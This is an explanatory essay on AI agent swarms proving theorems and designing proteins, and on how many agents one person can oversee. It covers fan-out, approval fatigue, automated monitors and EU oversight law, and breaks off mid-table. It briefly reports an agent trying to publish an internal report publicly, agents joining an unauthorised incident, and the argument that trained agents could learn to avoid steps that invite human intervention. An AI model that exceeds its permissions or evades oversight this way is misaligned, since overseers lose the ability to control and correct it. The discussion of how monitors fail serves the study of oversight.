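The simplest case began with a single prompt. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes how OpenAI used its model GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, which several mathematicians had proposed in the 1970s. It states that in any network of dots connected by lines, you can choose a set of loops so that every line belongs to exactly two of them, unless some line is the only link between two parts of the network. In a cube, for example, the outlines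 of the six faces work, because every edge borders two faces.

OpenAI chose the problem and told the model how to work on it, and the agents did the mathematics. In its published prompt, OpenAI told the model to delegate work to up to 64 agents in parallel, not to dismiss the problem just because nobody had solved it, and to work for at least eight hours before "even thinking of returning or giving up". Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said that most of the prompt was there to make the model put in enough effort. The prompt does not show that the proof needed 64 agents, because one agent with the same budget might also have found it.

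The proof is short and mostly combines methods that people had already tried, so specialists can read it and learn from it. Sutherland suspects that a reputation for difficulty puts people off some problems that have fairly easy solutions. If so, the agents' main advantage here may have been persistence.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's agents formalised a known proof, which means they rewrote it so that a computer can check every step. They used Lean, a programming language designed for this. Mathematicians skip steps that their readers will find obvious, but a proof in Lean must include them all.

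Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, chose the task of formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which mathematicians had been working towards for about two decades. Over 11 days in August 2026, dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic published the work in September. According to its *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics people wrote was a one-line statement of the goal. Peng occasionally set priorities, such as asking the agents to finish one of the major intermediate theorems soon.

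The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of what the others had done. They succeeded after moving to a platform that Peng had helped design. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform, which keeps the statement of each theorem separate from its proof. An agent can therefore prove a difficult theorem assuming that several easier ones, called lemmas, are true. Other agents then prove the lemmas or divide them further. A shared graph records which statements depend on which, so an agent can see what still needs proving.

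The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem divides roughly like this:

1. If Fermat's equation had a solution, the solution would define an unusual curve.
2. Wiles's argument shows that this curve would have to correspond to a highly symmetrical kind of function.
3. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet shows that the function would have to belong to a family that has no members, so the solution cannot exist.

Some agents can work on step 2 while others work on step 3, provided that both groups use the same statement of the result that connects the steps. If the steps do not fit together, Lean rejects the proof. An orchestrator that treated an annual cost as a five-year total would get no such warning.

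The agents also did some of the planning. Before starting on a statement, they usually had other agents check that it was true, which caught several false ones. One agent noticed that a lemma estimated to take a few days depended on Ribet's theorem, which was expected to take months.

Lean checked the finished proof, and another program confirmed that the agents had proved the standard statement of the theorem. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a five-year project at Imperial College London to formalise the theorem, repeated these checks. He wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his project's blog, that we learn "essentially nothing" mathematically from the work, because he was already 99.9% sure that the proof was right. Specialists already understood the argument, so nobody had to read 13 million lines to understand it. Buzzard's project will continue, partly because he promised to create a guide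 that helps people explore a more modern proof, which he doubts Anthropic will write.

### A thousand agents and a shared database

In November, Anthropic reported a second run with 1,000 agents. The team took 28.7 hours, and its proof was one-seventh as long as the first run's. Martin (2026) explains in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that one agent led and 999 helped, without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer them. The lead divided the problem and assigned the parts. All the agents could use a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Anthropic chose a database that could handle many changes at once, since hundreds of agents might try to update it together.

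The second team had a considerable head start. Anthropic gave it the final theorem, 59 intermediate milestones, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas that the first team had proved. It also used a newer model, so comparing the two teams' times is not a fair way to measure what extra agents contribute. Although no researcher was present during the run, people still directed it, because the list of milestones settled much of the strategy in advance.

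Anthropic used several safety measures because it judged that no single one can contain a team of agents. Each agent worked on an isolated virtual computer without internet access, and could reach the model, the database and the shared files only through a controlled gateway. An automatic filter checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions. The agents were also authorised to communicate through the database, whereas the message board in OpenAI's July incident was unauthorised.

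### What OpenAI proved about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, a point at which its speed grows without limit in finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer.

The official problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them would solve it. In statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force always keeps moving smoothly. In statements C and D, smooth motion can break down, and an outside force is allowed if it is also smooth. A and C concern a fluid that fills unlimited space, while B and D concern one whose motion repeats in every direction.

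In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved statements C and D of the Navier–Stokes prize problem. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and forms a vortex, which narrows, stretches and spins faster and faster, although its total energy stays finite. This solves the prize problem as the institute stated it, but does not settle whether the same thing can happen without an outside force, which many people might have taken to be the question.

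OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* argues that a company that had unambiguously solved the problem would claim the money. But it also notes that anyone can check the proof in Lean, so the proof's correctness does not depend on why OpenAI is declining the prize.

The winning group had about 10,000 agents and took 88 hours. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours formalising and checking the proof. People made several important decisions along the way:

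- They started the project on 1 September after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the institute's prize problems, and tried all the open ones.
- They gave different groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, some asking for a proof that motion stays smooth and others for a proof that it can break down.
- When a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, they moved agents from other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.
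- They used OpenAI's programming tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received this help.

Dan Roberts, an OpenAI researcher, compared this role to a bumblebee carrying pollen between groups, Metz reports in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. The staff also chose which lines of research to pursue, so the comparison slightly understates their role. But they could not have followed the work in detail, because the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. Reading one every ten seconds would take 7,500 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

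Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Madrid, had an even greater influence on the direction of the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the approach to them. They combined an infinite series of well-behaved solutions, or "layers", into one that had a singularity. Their method fell short of the prize's requirements only because the combined outside force was not smooth, and the agents overcame that last obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

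### The dispute over unpublished work

About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced results on closely related problems from a personal collaboration with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. They too had extended the Madrid approach to smooth forces, for the equations that describe fluids without friction. They had used several companies' AI models, including OpenAI's, and had entered their unpublished drafts into Codex.

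Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those drafts, but he said he did not know and did not accuse the company of doing so. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says it is unlikely, but cannot rule out, that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

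The similarities between the proofs are not enough to establish whether OpenAI's work drew on Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts. OpenAI solved a different version of the frictionless problem, one with no outside force, and Scientific American quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI as the source for the claim that its method there was also different. Its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, but the similarity could have come from either their drafts or earlier papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI offered to show the pair its prompts, which would reveal what its staff had told the agents but not what the model had learned in training. An independent examination of the training data would be more informative.

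OpenAI acknowledges that the rumour inspired the project, so news of other people's progress helped determine what 10,000 agents worked on. Axios describes the wider issue as whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished discoveries. A ministry that gives its confidential plans to a supplier's swarm should ask the same question.

### Why people can trust a proof that nobody has read

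Lean checks a proof the same way whether a mathematician, an agent or a team of dishonest agents wrote it. The statement is a precise specification that the proof has to meet, and a relatively small program checks each step against fixed rules of logic. Finding the steps may take 10,000 agents and several million dollars, but a computer can check them, given enough time. Buzzard reports that the first Fermat proof takes nearly 20 times as long to process as Lean's entire mathematics library.

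People still have to check that the statement in Lean means what they think it means. For example, "every whole number between 5 and 6 is prime" is true, but only because there are no such numbers. An agent could similarly prove an impressive-looking theorem whose conditions nothing can satisfy, or leave out a condition that matters. Chen and colleagues cite an audit that found that only about 43% of proved statements matched their intended meaning.

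Prove2Me deals with this by asking people to check only the main goal, the definitions it uses and the most important milestones, each of which they must confirm individually. To help people who cannot read Lean, an agent that has not seen the original statement translates the Lean version back into ordinary mathematics, and the person compares the translation with the original. People do not need to check the thousands of other lemmas. A badly stated lemma may be useless, but it cannot make a false goal provable as long as Lean requires a proof of it.

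This division of labour between people and a swarm is unusually good. People decide what they want to know and check a few pages. Lean checks the millions of lines of proof, so people don't have to read them or trust the agents that wrote them. Correlated errors are also much less dangerous, because Lean will reject a proof that relies on a mistaken belief about a lemma even if all 1,000 agents share that belief.

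Most of an official's judgements have no verifier like this. A program can check that the payments in the hedgerow budget add up to the total, but not that the number of farms is right or that enough farmers will join. Nobody could write a specification for whether the birds are worth the money without first making the judgement the official wanted help with. The official therefore has to supervise the agents' work in other ways, and this gets harder as the number of agents grows.

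The same difference affects how companies train models. Metz explains that companies let a model attempt thousands of mathematical problems and learn which methods lead to right answers, but right answers are hard to define in ethics or philosophy. So a swarm's success in mathematics may be weak evidence that it can advise a minister well. Even in mathematics, Lean cannot show whether a theorem is important or where its ideas came from.

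### Two systems built around scientists

Biologists can test an idea in a laboratory, although experiments are slower than checking a proof in Lean and can give misleading results. Two systems rely on laboratory experiments, and each gives a scientist a clear role from the start.

In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), published in *Nature*, Swanson, Wu and colleagues asked a team of agents to design nanobodies that would attach to recent variants of the COVID-19 virus. Nanobodies are small proteins similar to antibodies. The researchers chose the problem and set the agendas for the agents' meetings. An agent acting as principal investigator led agents specialising in immunology, computational biology and machine learning, and another agent criticised their proposals. The agents decided to modify four known nanobodies instead of starting from scratch,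 and chose the software to use.

The agent team produced 92 nanobody designs, which people then made and tested. Two attached better to a recent variant of the virus while still attaching strongly to the original. This is a promising early result, but a nanobody that attaches to a virus may not protect a patient. People wrote only about 1% of the words in the project's discussions, but that is a poor measure of how much they decided, because one sentence in an agenda can determine what a dozen meetings are about, and their experiments determined which designs were credible.

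*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that focuses on an earlier stage of research. A scientist writes a research goal, and agents propose hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in a tournament and improve the most successful ones. The scientist can add ideas or criticisms at any stage, and decides what to test. The tournament measures which hypotheses other agents find convincing, so it can't replace an experiment.

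The system suggested existing drugs that might treat a type of leukaemia. Experts chose which ones to test, and some of those inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory. In another test, researchers at Imperial College London asked it how some pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and it proposed the explanation that they had already confirmed but not yet published. However, some of the groundwork was in the team's earlier papers, and only people who already knew the answer could recognise immediately that the proposal was right.

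Newer work tested the co-scientist's suggestions on questions nobody had yet answered. In *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (2025), Guan and colleagues used it to look for treatments for liver scarring. It suggested three kinds of drug, and two of them reduced scarring in small, lab-grown clusters of human liver tissue. The effective drugs included vorinostat, which doctors already use to treat a form of cancer. Researchers would still need clinical trials to find out whether it helps patients with liver scarring.

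In both systems, people receive something they can understand, such as a proposed mechanism or a modified protein, and decide whether it deserves months of laboratory time. That choice requires judgement as long as laboratories can't test every hypothesis. If robots could do so cheaply, scientists would have less reason to choose among hypotheses, though they would still have to decide which diseases to study and what risks to accept.

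### Is a solution worth much without understanding?

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because a solution is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding.

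Terence Tao, who was among them, had similarly told Metz that mathematicians learn from the effort of solving a problem. He compared using AI to having a machine lift weights for you at the gym. He also compared OpenAI to a guide who finds a path to a hidden waterfall. The path has some value, but others then follow it and spend less time looking for their own.

Buckmaster and Alpöge's experience supports part of this complaint. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster called the first proof that Alpöge's AI model produced the most horrendous he had ever read. Lean had confirmed by 22 August that their result was correct, but the pair wanted more time to turn it into something elegant. After news of their progress reached OpenAI, competition led them to publish before they had time to explain the proof well, and Buckmaster apologised that one of the papers was "AI slop".

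Others welcome the results. Fefferman said he was "thrilled" that someone had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Buzzard is excited about formalisation because it could expose gaps in published proofs and make reviewing new ones less painful. Some papers in his field rely on results that are supposedly "known to the experts", and formalising those papers would require stating exactly what had been assumed. Anthropic also argues that formal proofs may be the only feasible way to keep up with the number of results AI produces, but agrees that they should not replace explanations people can understand.

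These replies are most convincing for projects like Fermat, where people already understood the mathematics and the agents added certainty. They are less convincing for Navier–Stokes. Real fluids consist of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast, so knowing that a singularity exists has no immediate practical use. People wanted the answer in large part for what mathematicians would learn by finding it.

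Mathematicians can still learn by studying the proof, as students do with proofs they did not discover. OpenAI published a written version for this purpose, and specialists may find ideas in it that help with the case where there is no outside force. But somebody has to spend months studying it, and universities and journals have usually given more credit for solving a problem than for explaining someone else's solution. They may have to reward explanation more if they want people to keep understanding mathematics.

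The balance is different when people mainly need an answer. A patient can benefit from a drug even if nobody fully understands how it works, provided trials show it is safe and effective. The hedgerow scheme falls in between. The minister needs a good decision, but also has to explain it to farmers and change it when circumstances change, which will be difficult if the only reason anyone can give is that the swarm recommended it.

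## How many agents can one person oversee?

OpenAI's staff could leave 10,000 agents to work unsupervised on a mathematical problem because Lean would check the result. An official whose agents are analysing the hedgerow scheme has no such program and has to find the errors personally. A person's span of oversight is the number of agents they can supervise while still noticing and correcting the agents' errors. Engineers were estimating a similar number for robots long before language-model agents existed.

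### The fan-out formula

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich use "fan-out" for the number of robots a person can operate effectively at once. They estimate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction effort, which is roughly how much of the person's time each intervention takes.

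fan-out = neglect time / interaction effort + 1

Suppose each of the official's agents can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention. The formula gives 20/4 + 1 = 6 agents. After helping the first agent, the official spends 20 minutes helping the other five, and by then the first needs help again.

The limit would rise to 11 agents if each agent could work alone for twice as long or needed half as much attention. But Olsen and Goodrich warn that the two quantities affect each other. If the official spends 10 minutes writing each agent more detailed instructions so that it can work alone for 40 minutes, the limit falls to five. A long neglect time can also mean that a robot is slow, so it needs attention less often without getting more done.

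### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats an agent as fine until its performance visibly drops. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that seems to be doing well because it is moving quickly towards its target, but is heading into a dead end. In their experiments, people often stepped in before the robot detected a problem, which they could do only because they were watching. An agent summarising the wrong hedgerow scheme won't ask for help either, so the official has to spend time on agents that report no problem.

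Switching between agents takes time too. Olsen and Goodrich expect interaction effort to rise with the number of robots, partly because people can remember only a limited amount about what each one is doing. If the official needs a minute to recall what an agent was doing, each intervention takes five minutes and the limit falls from six agents to five. If the official also spends three minutes per agent in every cycle looking for unreported errors, each agent takes eight minutes in every 25, and the limit falls to three.

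The example also assumes that agents need help one at a time. Suppose instead that the times vary randomly around the same averages of 20 and 4 minutes, following the exponential distribution standard in queueing theory. With six agents, one that needed help would find the official busy with another about 72% of the time and would wait nearly six minutes on average. Yet the official would be idle for 19% of the day. With three agents, the average wait would be about a minute and a half. An official who wants to respond quickly therefore has to accept a good deal of idle time, which a ministry may mistake for spare capacity.

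The official also has to judge how long each agent can safely work alone. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found in *Fan-Out Revisited* that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people can manage. Their model separates how long a robot can work alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. As the gap between these times grows, the number of robots the supervisor can actually manage falls further below the theoretical limit. If each agent can work alone for 20 minutes, an official who trusts it for only 10 can manage three agents. One who leaves each agent for 40 minutes could attend to 11, but each would be stuck or going wrong for half of that time. Only five would be doing useful work at any moment, the same number as if the official had judged the time correctly and managed six agents.

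### One commander and 100 robots

A field study with real robots seems to put the limit far higher. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. DARPA, a US military research agency, ran a programme called OFFSET in which teams sent swarms of small drones and ground robots to search mock towns. At the final exercise, in November 2021, a commander usually directed the team's whole swarm alone, using a virtual-reality headset and without seeing the vehicles directly. The robots looked for markers that represented bombs, enemies, useful intelligence and a high-value target, and some markers could disable them.

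The size of the swarm varied. In one two-hour shift, the commander started with 91 real vehicles, later gained 30 simulated ones, and sent out 103 different vehicles. In another shift, more than 100 simulated vehicles were working at once.

An algorithm estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and from the noise around them. A score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. Only 377 of 12,181 estimates, about 3%, reached that level. The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, during a shift when the communications network kept failing. Overload was also more common when the work was busy, at 16% of estimates during a 35-minute demonstration for visitors.

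These figures come from only two people, both of whom had helped develop the system. The researchers could not measure visual workload, a major part of the job, because the commanders could not wear an eye tracker with the headset. Instead, they used average values from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. The algorithm measured strain but not accuracy, so a commander could have shown little strain while missing a lot.

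The commanders coped with so many robots mainly by not supervising them individually. They gave an order such as "survey this building", and software chose suitable vehicles nearby. The robots planned their own routes and tried to free themselves when they got stuck. The team had prepared and simulated its plans beforehand, and the opening plan in the 91-vehicle shift contained only eight orders. Other people changed the batteries, watched for safety problems and revived disabled drones.

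The commanders struggled when they lost these advantages. One felt "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose vehicles. Both said picking vehicles individually added to their workload, and one called it tedious and error-prone. At one point, the robots' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date, and a commander described "flying blind".

In the one shift when two commanders worked together, they divided the town between them. One reported less work than usual, but the other reported more, because of the extra talking and having to work out whose orders had caused what.

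### Why software agents may be harder to follow

Language-model agents could be harder to supervise than the robots were. A commander can see on a map that a drone has stopped or that its battery is low, whereas a hedgerow agent's progress is mostly text, and the official may have to read much of it to judge its quality. The robots also carried out a fixed set of manoeuvres, while a language-model agent can choose its own method, including one nobody expected.

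Group orders also help less when every agent has a different task. The official can use one instruction to tell 20 agents to summarise 20 earlier schemes, but checking the cost estimate doesn't help with checking the analysis of bird surveys. Agents can also produce text much faster than anyone can read it, as with the 2.7 million messages behind the Navier–Stokes proof.

Software agents do have some advantages. The official can usually pause one without causing an accident, reread a full record of what it did, and take a day to check its analysis before anyone acts on it. These advantages are much greater for agents that only read and write documents than for agents that send emails, make payments or delete files.

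### How people supervise agents in practice

Some of the best data on this come from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including many with the company's programming agent, Claude Code. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%.

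But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the period from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change in method, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That may be a sensible way to supervise, but the data do not show how many errors people missed. Only some interruptions were corrections. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, people had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

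People were also less involved in harder work. Across Anthropic's wider customer base, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds, so people may check least on the tasks where an agent has the most chances to make a mistake.

The length of a turn gives a rough idea of fan-out. In early 2026, the typical turn lasted about 45 seconds. If a user took another 45 seconds to read the result and reply, the formula would give a limit of two agents. About one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. If the user spent five minutes on each of those results, the limit would be ten. Newer models can work alone for longer, but they may also produce more for the user to check.

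### Approval fatigue

Asking a person to approve every action can be less safe than it looks, because people who receive many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem approval fatigue.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. Users were far more critical of the agent's plans, rejecting 39% of them. Plans may get more attention because they come up less often and people have opinions about what they want built.

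Anthropic then ran an experiment similar to the test suggested earlier, in which faulty analyses are added to the official's daily pile. It paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An official overseeing six agents that each made ten requests an hour would reach 50 requests in 50 minutes.

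An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only 6 that the check had allowed. Together, the two would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, so the testers added less than one percentage point.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was about to make auto mode the default on several of its plans. The testers also had less reason to be careful than they would at work, since the code was not theirs. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests do not lead to safe behaviour, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the commands. Willison also wants more independent evidence for Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists instructions hidden in web pages and files.

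The experiment tested whether people notice a dangerous command, which is easier to recognise than a weak argument. Officials reading their fiftieth summary of the week would probably not be much better at noticing that nobody had asked about tenant farmers.

### Losing the skill to check

Supervising well also requires knowledge that people tend to get by doing the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people with the hardest cases but takes away the routine practice that would prepare them.

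*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports signs of this among doctors in Poland who had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel. When they worked without AI, they found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. The study was observational, so differences between patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

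People may also fail to learn a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a supervisor of programming agents most needs. The experiment was short, and some participants who used the assistant to understand the material did well.

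The ministry risks adding agents while the number each official can oversee falls. By the fan-out formula, if each agent works unattended for 20 minutes and the time needed to check it rises from 4 minutes to 20, an official could manage two agents instead of six.

### Is the limit fewer than ten?

Davenport guesses that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents, and wants governments to outlaw large swarms, arguing that above this level no person or group could follow everything the agents do. The article gives no data for the figure.

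The OFFSET study is a counterexample to Davenport's claim if keeping track means directing a group towards a goal, but much weaker evidence against it if keeping track means knowing what each agent is doing. This is because the commanders left most of that to software and struggled when they had to deal with vehicles individually.

The fan-out formula can give a limit of two, ten or fifty agents, depending on the work. An official could probably follow 30 agents that each send one short, checkable answer a day. The approval experiment suggests that even one agent can be too many if it asks for permission 50 times in a session. So the limit seems to depend more on how many judgements a person has to make, and how long each one takes to make well, than on the number of agents.

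None of these studies directly measured how many language-model agents one person can oversee. To do so, researchers would have to give people different numbers of agents, plant errors in the agents' work and count how many the people caught. Until someone does that, "fewer than ten" is a reasonable rule of thumb for agents doing separate, complicated tasks that the official needs to understand. But it is a poor basis for a legal limit. Such a limit would have banned the swarm that proved the Navier–Stokes result, even though people could check that proof without following what the agents did.

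### Supervising by exception

The usual reply to Davenport is that people can supervise by exception, seeing only the cases that an agent or an automated monitor flags. Vorwerck (2026) makes the practical case for this at Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, arguing that a person who reviews every command becomes the bottleneck when agents work for hours or in parallel.

Automated monitors can be very good at catching dangerous actions. Anthropic describes a case where Claude failed to upload an internal report and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. An official responsible for 100 agents might easily have missed the attempt.

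Whether the official can cope depends on how many alerts the monitor raises. Suppose 100 agents each take ten actions an hour, and 10 of those 1,000 actions are harmful. A monitor that catches 89% of harmful actions flags about nine of them and misses one. If it also flags 5% of the harmless actions, it raises about 50 false alarms. The official then gets about 59 alerts an hour, most of them false, and is likely to develop approval fatigue again. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more harmful actions.

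Supervision by exception also depends on errors looking unusual. A monitor can flag an action that breaks a rule against publishing internal documents, but it can't flag an orchestrator's failure to ask about tenant farmers unless someone has already thought of that question.

Agents can flag their own uncertainty, but not when they are confidently wrong. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

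If 10 supervising agents each watch 10 others and report to the official, the official has only 10 reports to read. But errors can be correlated, because a supervisor that runs on the same model as its team may miss the same mistakes its team does. Agents can also take part in what they are supposed to prevent, as many did in the July 2026 incident. Davenport reports that the approach in a Google DeepMind paper relies on agents monitoring one another, but that its authors admit nobody has worked out how to do this.

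Finally, somebody has to be able to handle the exceptions. An official who receives an alert about an agent they have ignored for three hours needs time to understand what it was doing and enough knowledge to tell whether the monitor is right. The cases that reach people are also likely to be the ones that were hardest for the agents and monitors. Supervision by exception can greatly increase the number of agents one person is responsible for, but how many more that person can actually oversee depends on the errors that nobody flags.

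### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An agent swarm that only analysed a hedgerow scheme would probably fall outside that category. INNOQ's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system, monitor it, intervene and override it.

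*Article 14* also requires providers to enable overseers to detect anomalies and unexpected performance and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, two people should verify a biometric identification system's result before anyone acts on it. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also give overseers the training, authority and support they need.

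These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that came into force on 27 July, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. The trade federation Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

Article 14 sets no maximum number of agents per person, and it is unclear how a company would prove that its oversight of a swarm is effective. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act does not define "agent", although its definition of an AI system covers agents. When they wrote in April 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and the technical standard for human oversight was still a working draft. Companies therefore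 had to interpret the requirement largely for themselves.

Nannini and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding results, could lead it to evade oversight. For example, an agent might learn that it finishes more tasks by avoiding steps that prompt a person to intervene. They conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour changes during use in ways that nobody can trace.

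Much will depend on how regulators interpret the word "effectively". A company could give one person a dashboard of 500 agents, a course on automation bias and a stop button. The company might comply if regulators looked only at what that person was able to do, but it might well fail if they planted errors and counted how many the person caught, as Anthropic did with its testers.

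## Which arrangements keep human judgement effective?

Defra, the real counterpart of the farming ministry, used the simplest arrangement, in which agents do the analysis and a person approves it or sends it back. Defra expected this step to control quality, but its 2025 trial did not test whether it did. The team showed that it could build the swarm, and tried it with two variants of Claude. It published no figures on how often reviewers sent an analysis back, how long they spent reading or how many errors they caught. It also concluded that the interface for supervising agents needed more design work. These gaps are reasonable for a two-month proof of concept.

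### Can overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that approval steps tend to get weaker with use, because "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has four steps:

1. To oversee an agent well, a person has to know the subject, follow what the agent is doing and think critically about it.
2. Agents make this hard by producing text faster than people can read it. People respond with shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming that an agent will follow its plan.
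3. People's knowledge and attention decline as they lose practice, the problem Bainbridge described.
4. Developers may train later models on what people approved. If tired people approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, models will learn to write more of them.

The third step has the most support, including the studies of doctors and programmers described above. The fourth is still a hypothesis, but a plausible one, because people already tend to prefer models that agree with them.

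Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. It is still unclear how well people will adapt, because experienced users of Claude Code supervise differently from beginners, but nobody knows whether they catch more errors. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with a second objection, that better explanations will solve the problem, but they point out that reading an explanation takes attention, and that no explanation can make up for a long shift or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject.

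If they are right, a ministry should choose carefully when to ask for an official's judgement. It has at least five options.

### Approving the plan and the steps nobody can undo

The official could approve the plan before the agents start, and after that only the irreversible steps. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that works this way. Its orchestrator drafts a plan in ordinary language, which the user can edit and must accept before work begins. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks the user before uploading a file, but not before scrolling a web page. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, another language model decides whether to ask.

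Under this arrangement, the official has to think for a few minutes about what the analysis should cover. Noticing at this stage that no agent will ask about tenant farmers also saves the most work. People do seem to pay attention to plans, since Claude Code's users reject them far more often than they reject individual requests. But a plan can be too vague to reveal an omission. On three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues used, the typical plan had only two steps.

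A good plan doesn't guarantee a good result either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used the prototype for three errands at once. They could edit the plans, watch the agents and take over at any time. The result was still wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. One person believed a log that showed three items added to the basket, when the agent had added two. Newer models would make fewer of these mistakes, but people may be no better at noticing the ones that remain.

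Approving individual steps has another weakness, which is that a harmless-looking step can complete something the user has forbidden. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoices into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 people requests like this, half of them unsafe, with different amounts of information:

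| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical time |
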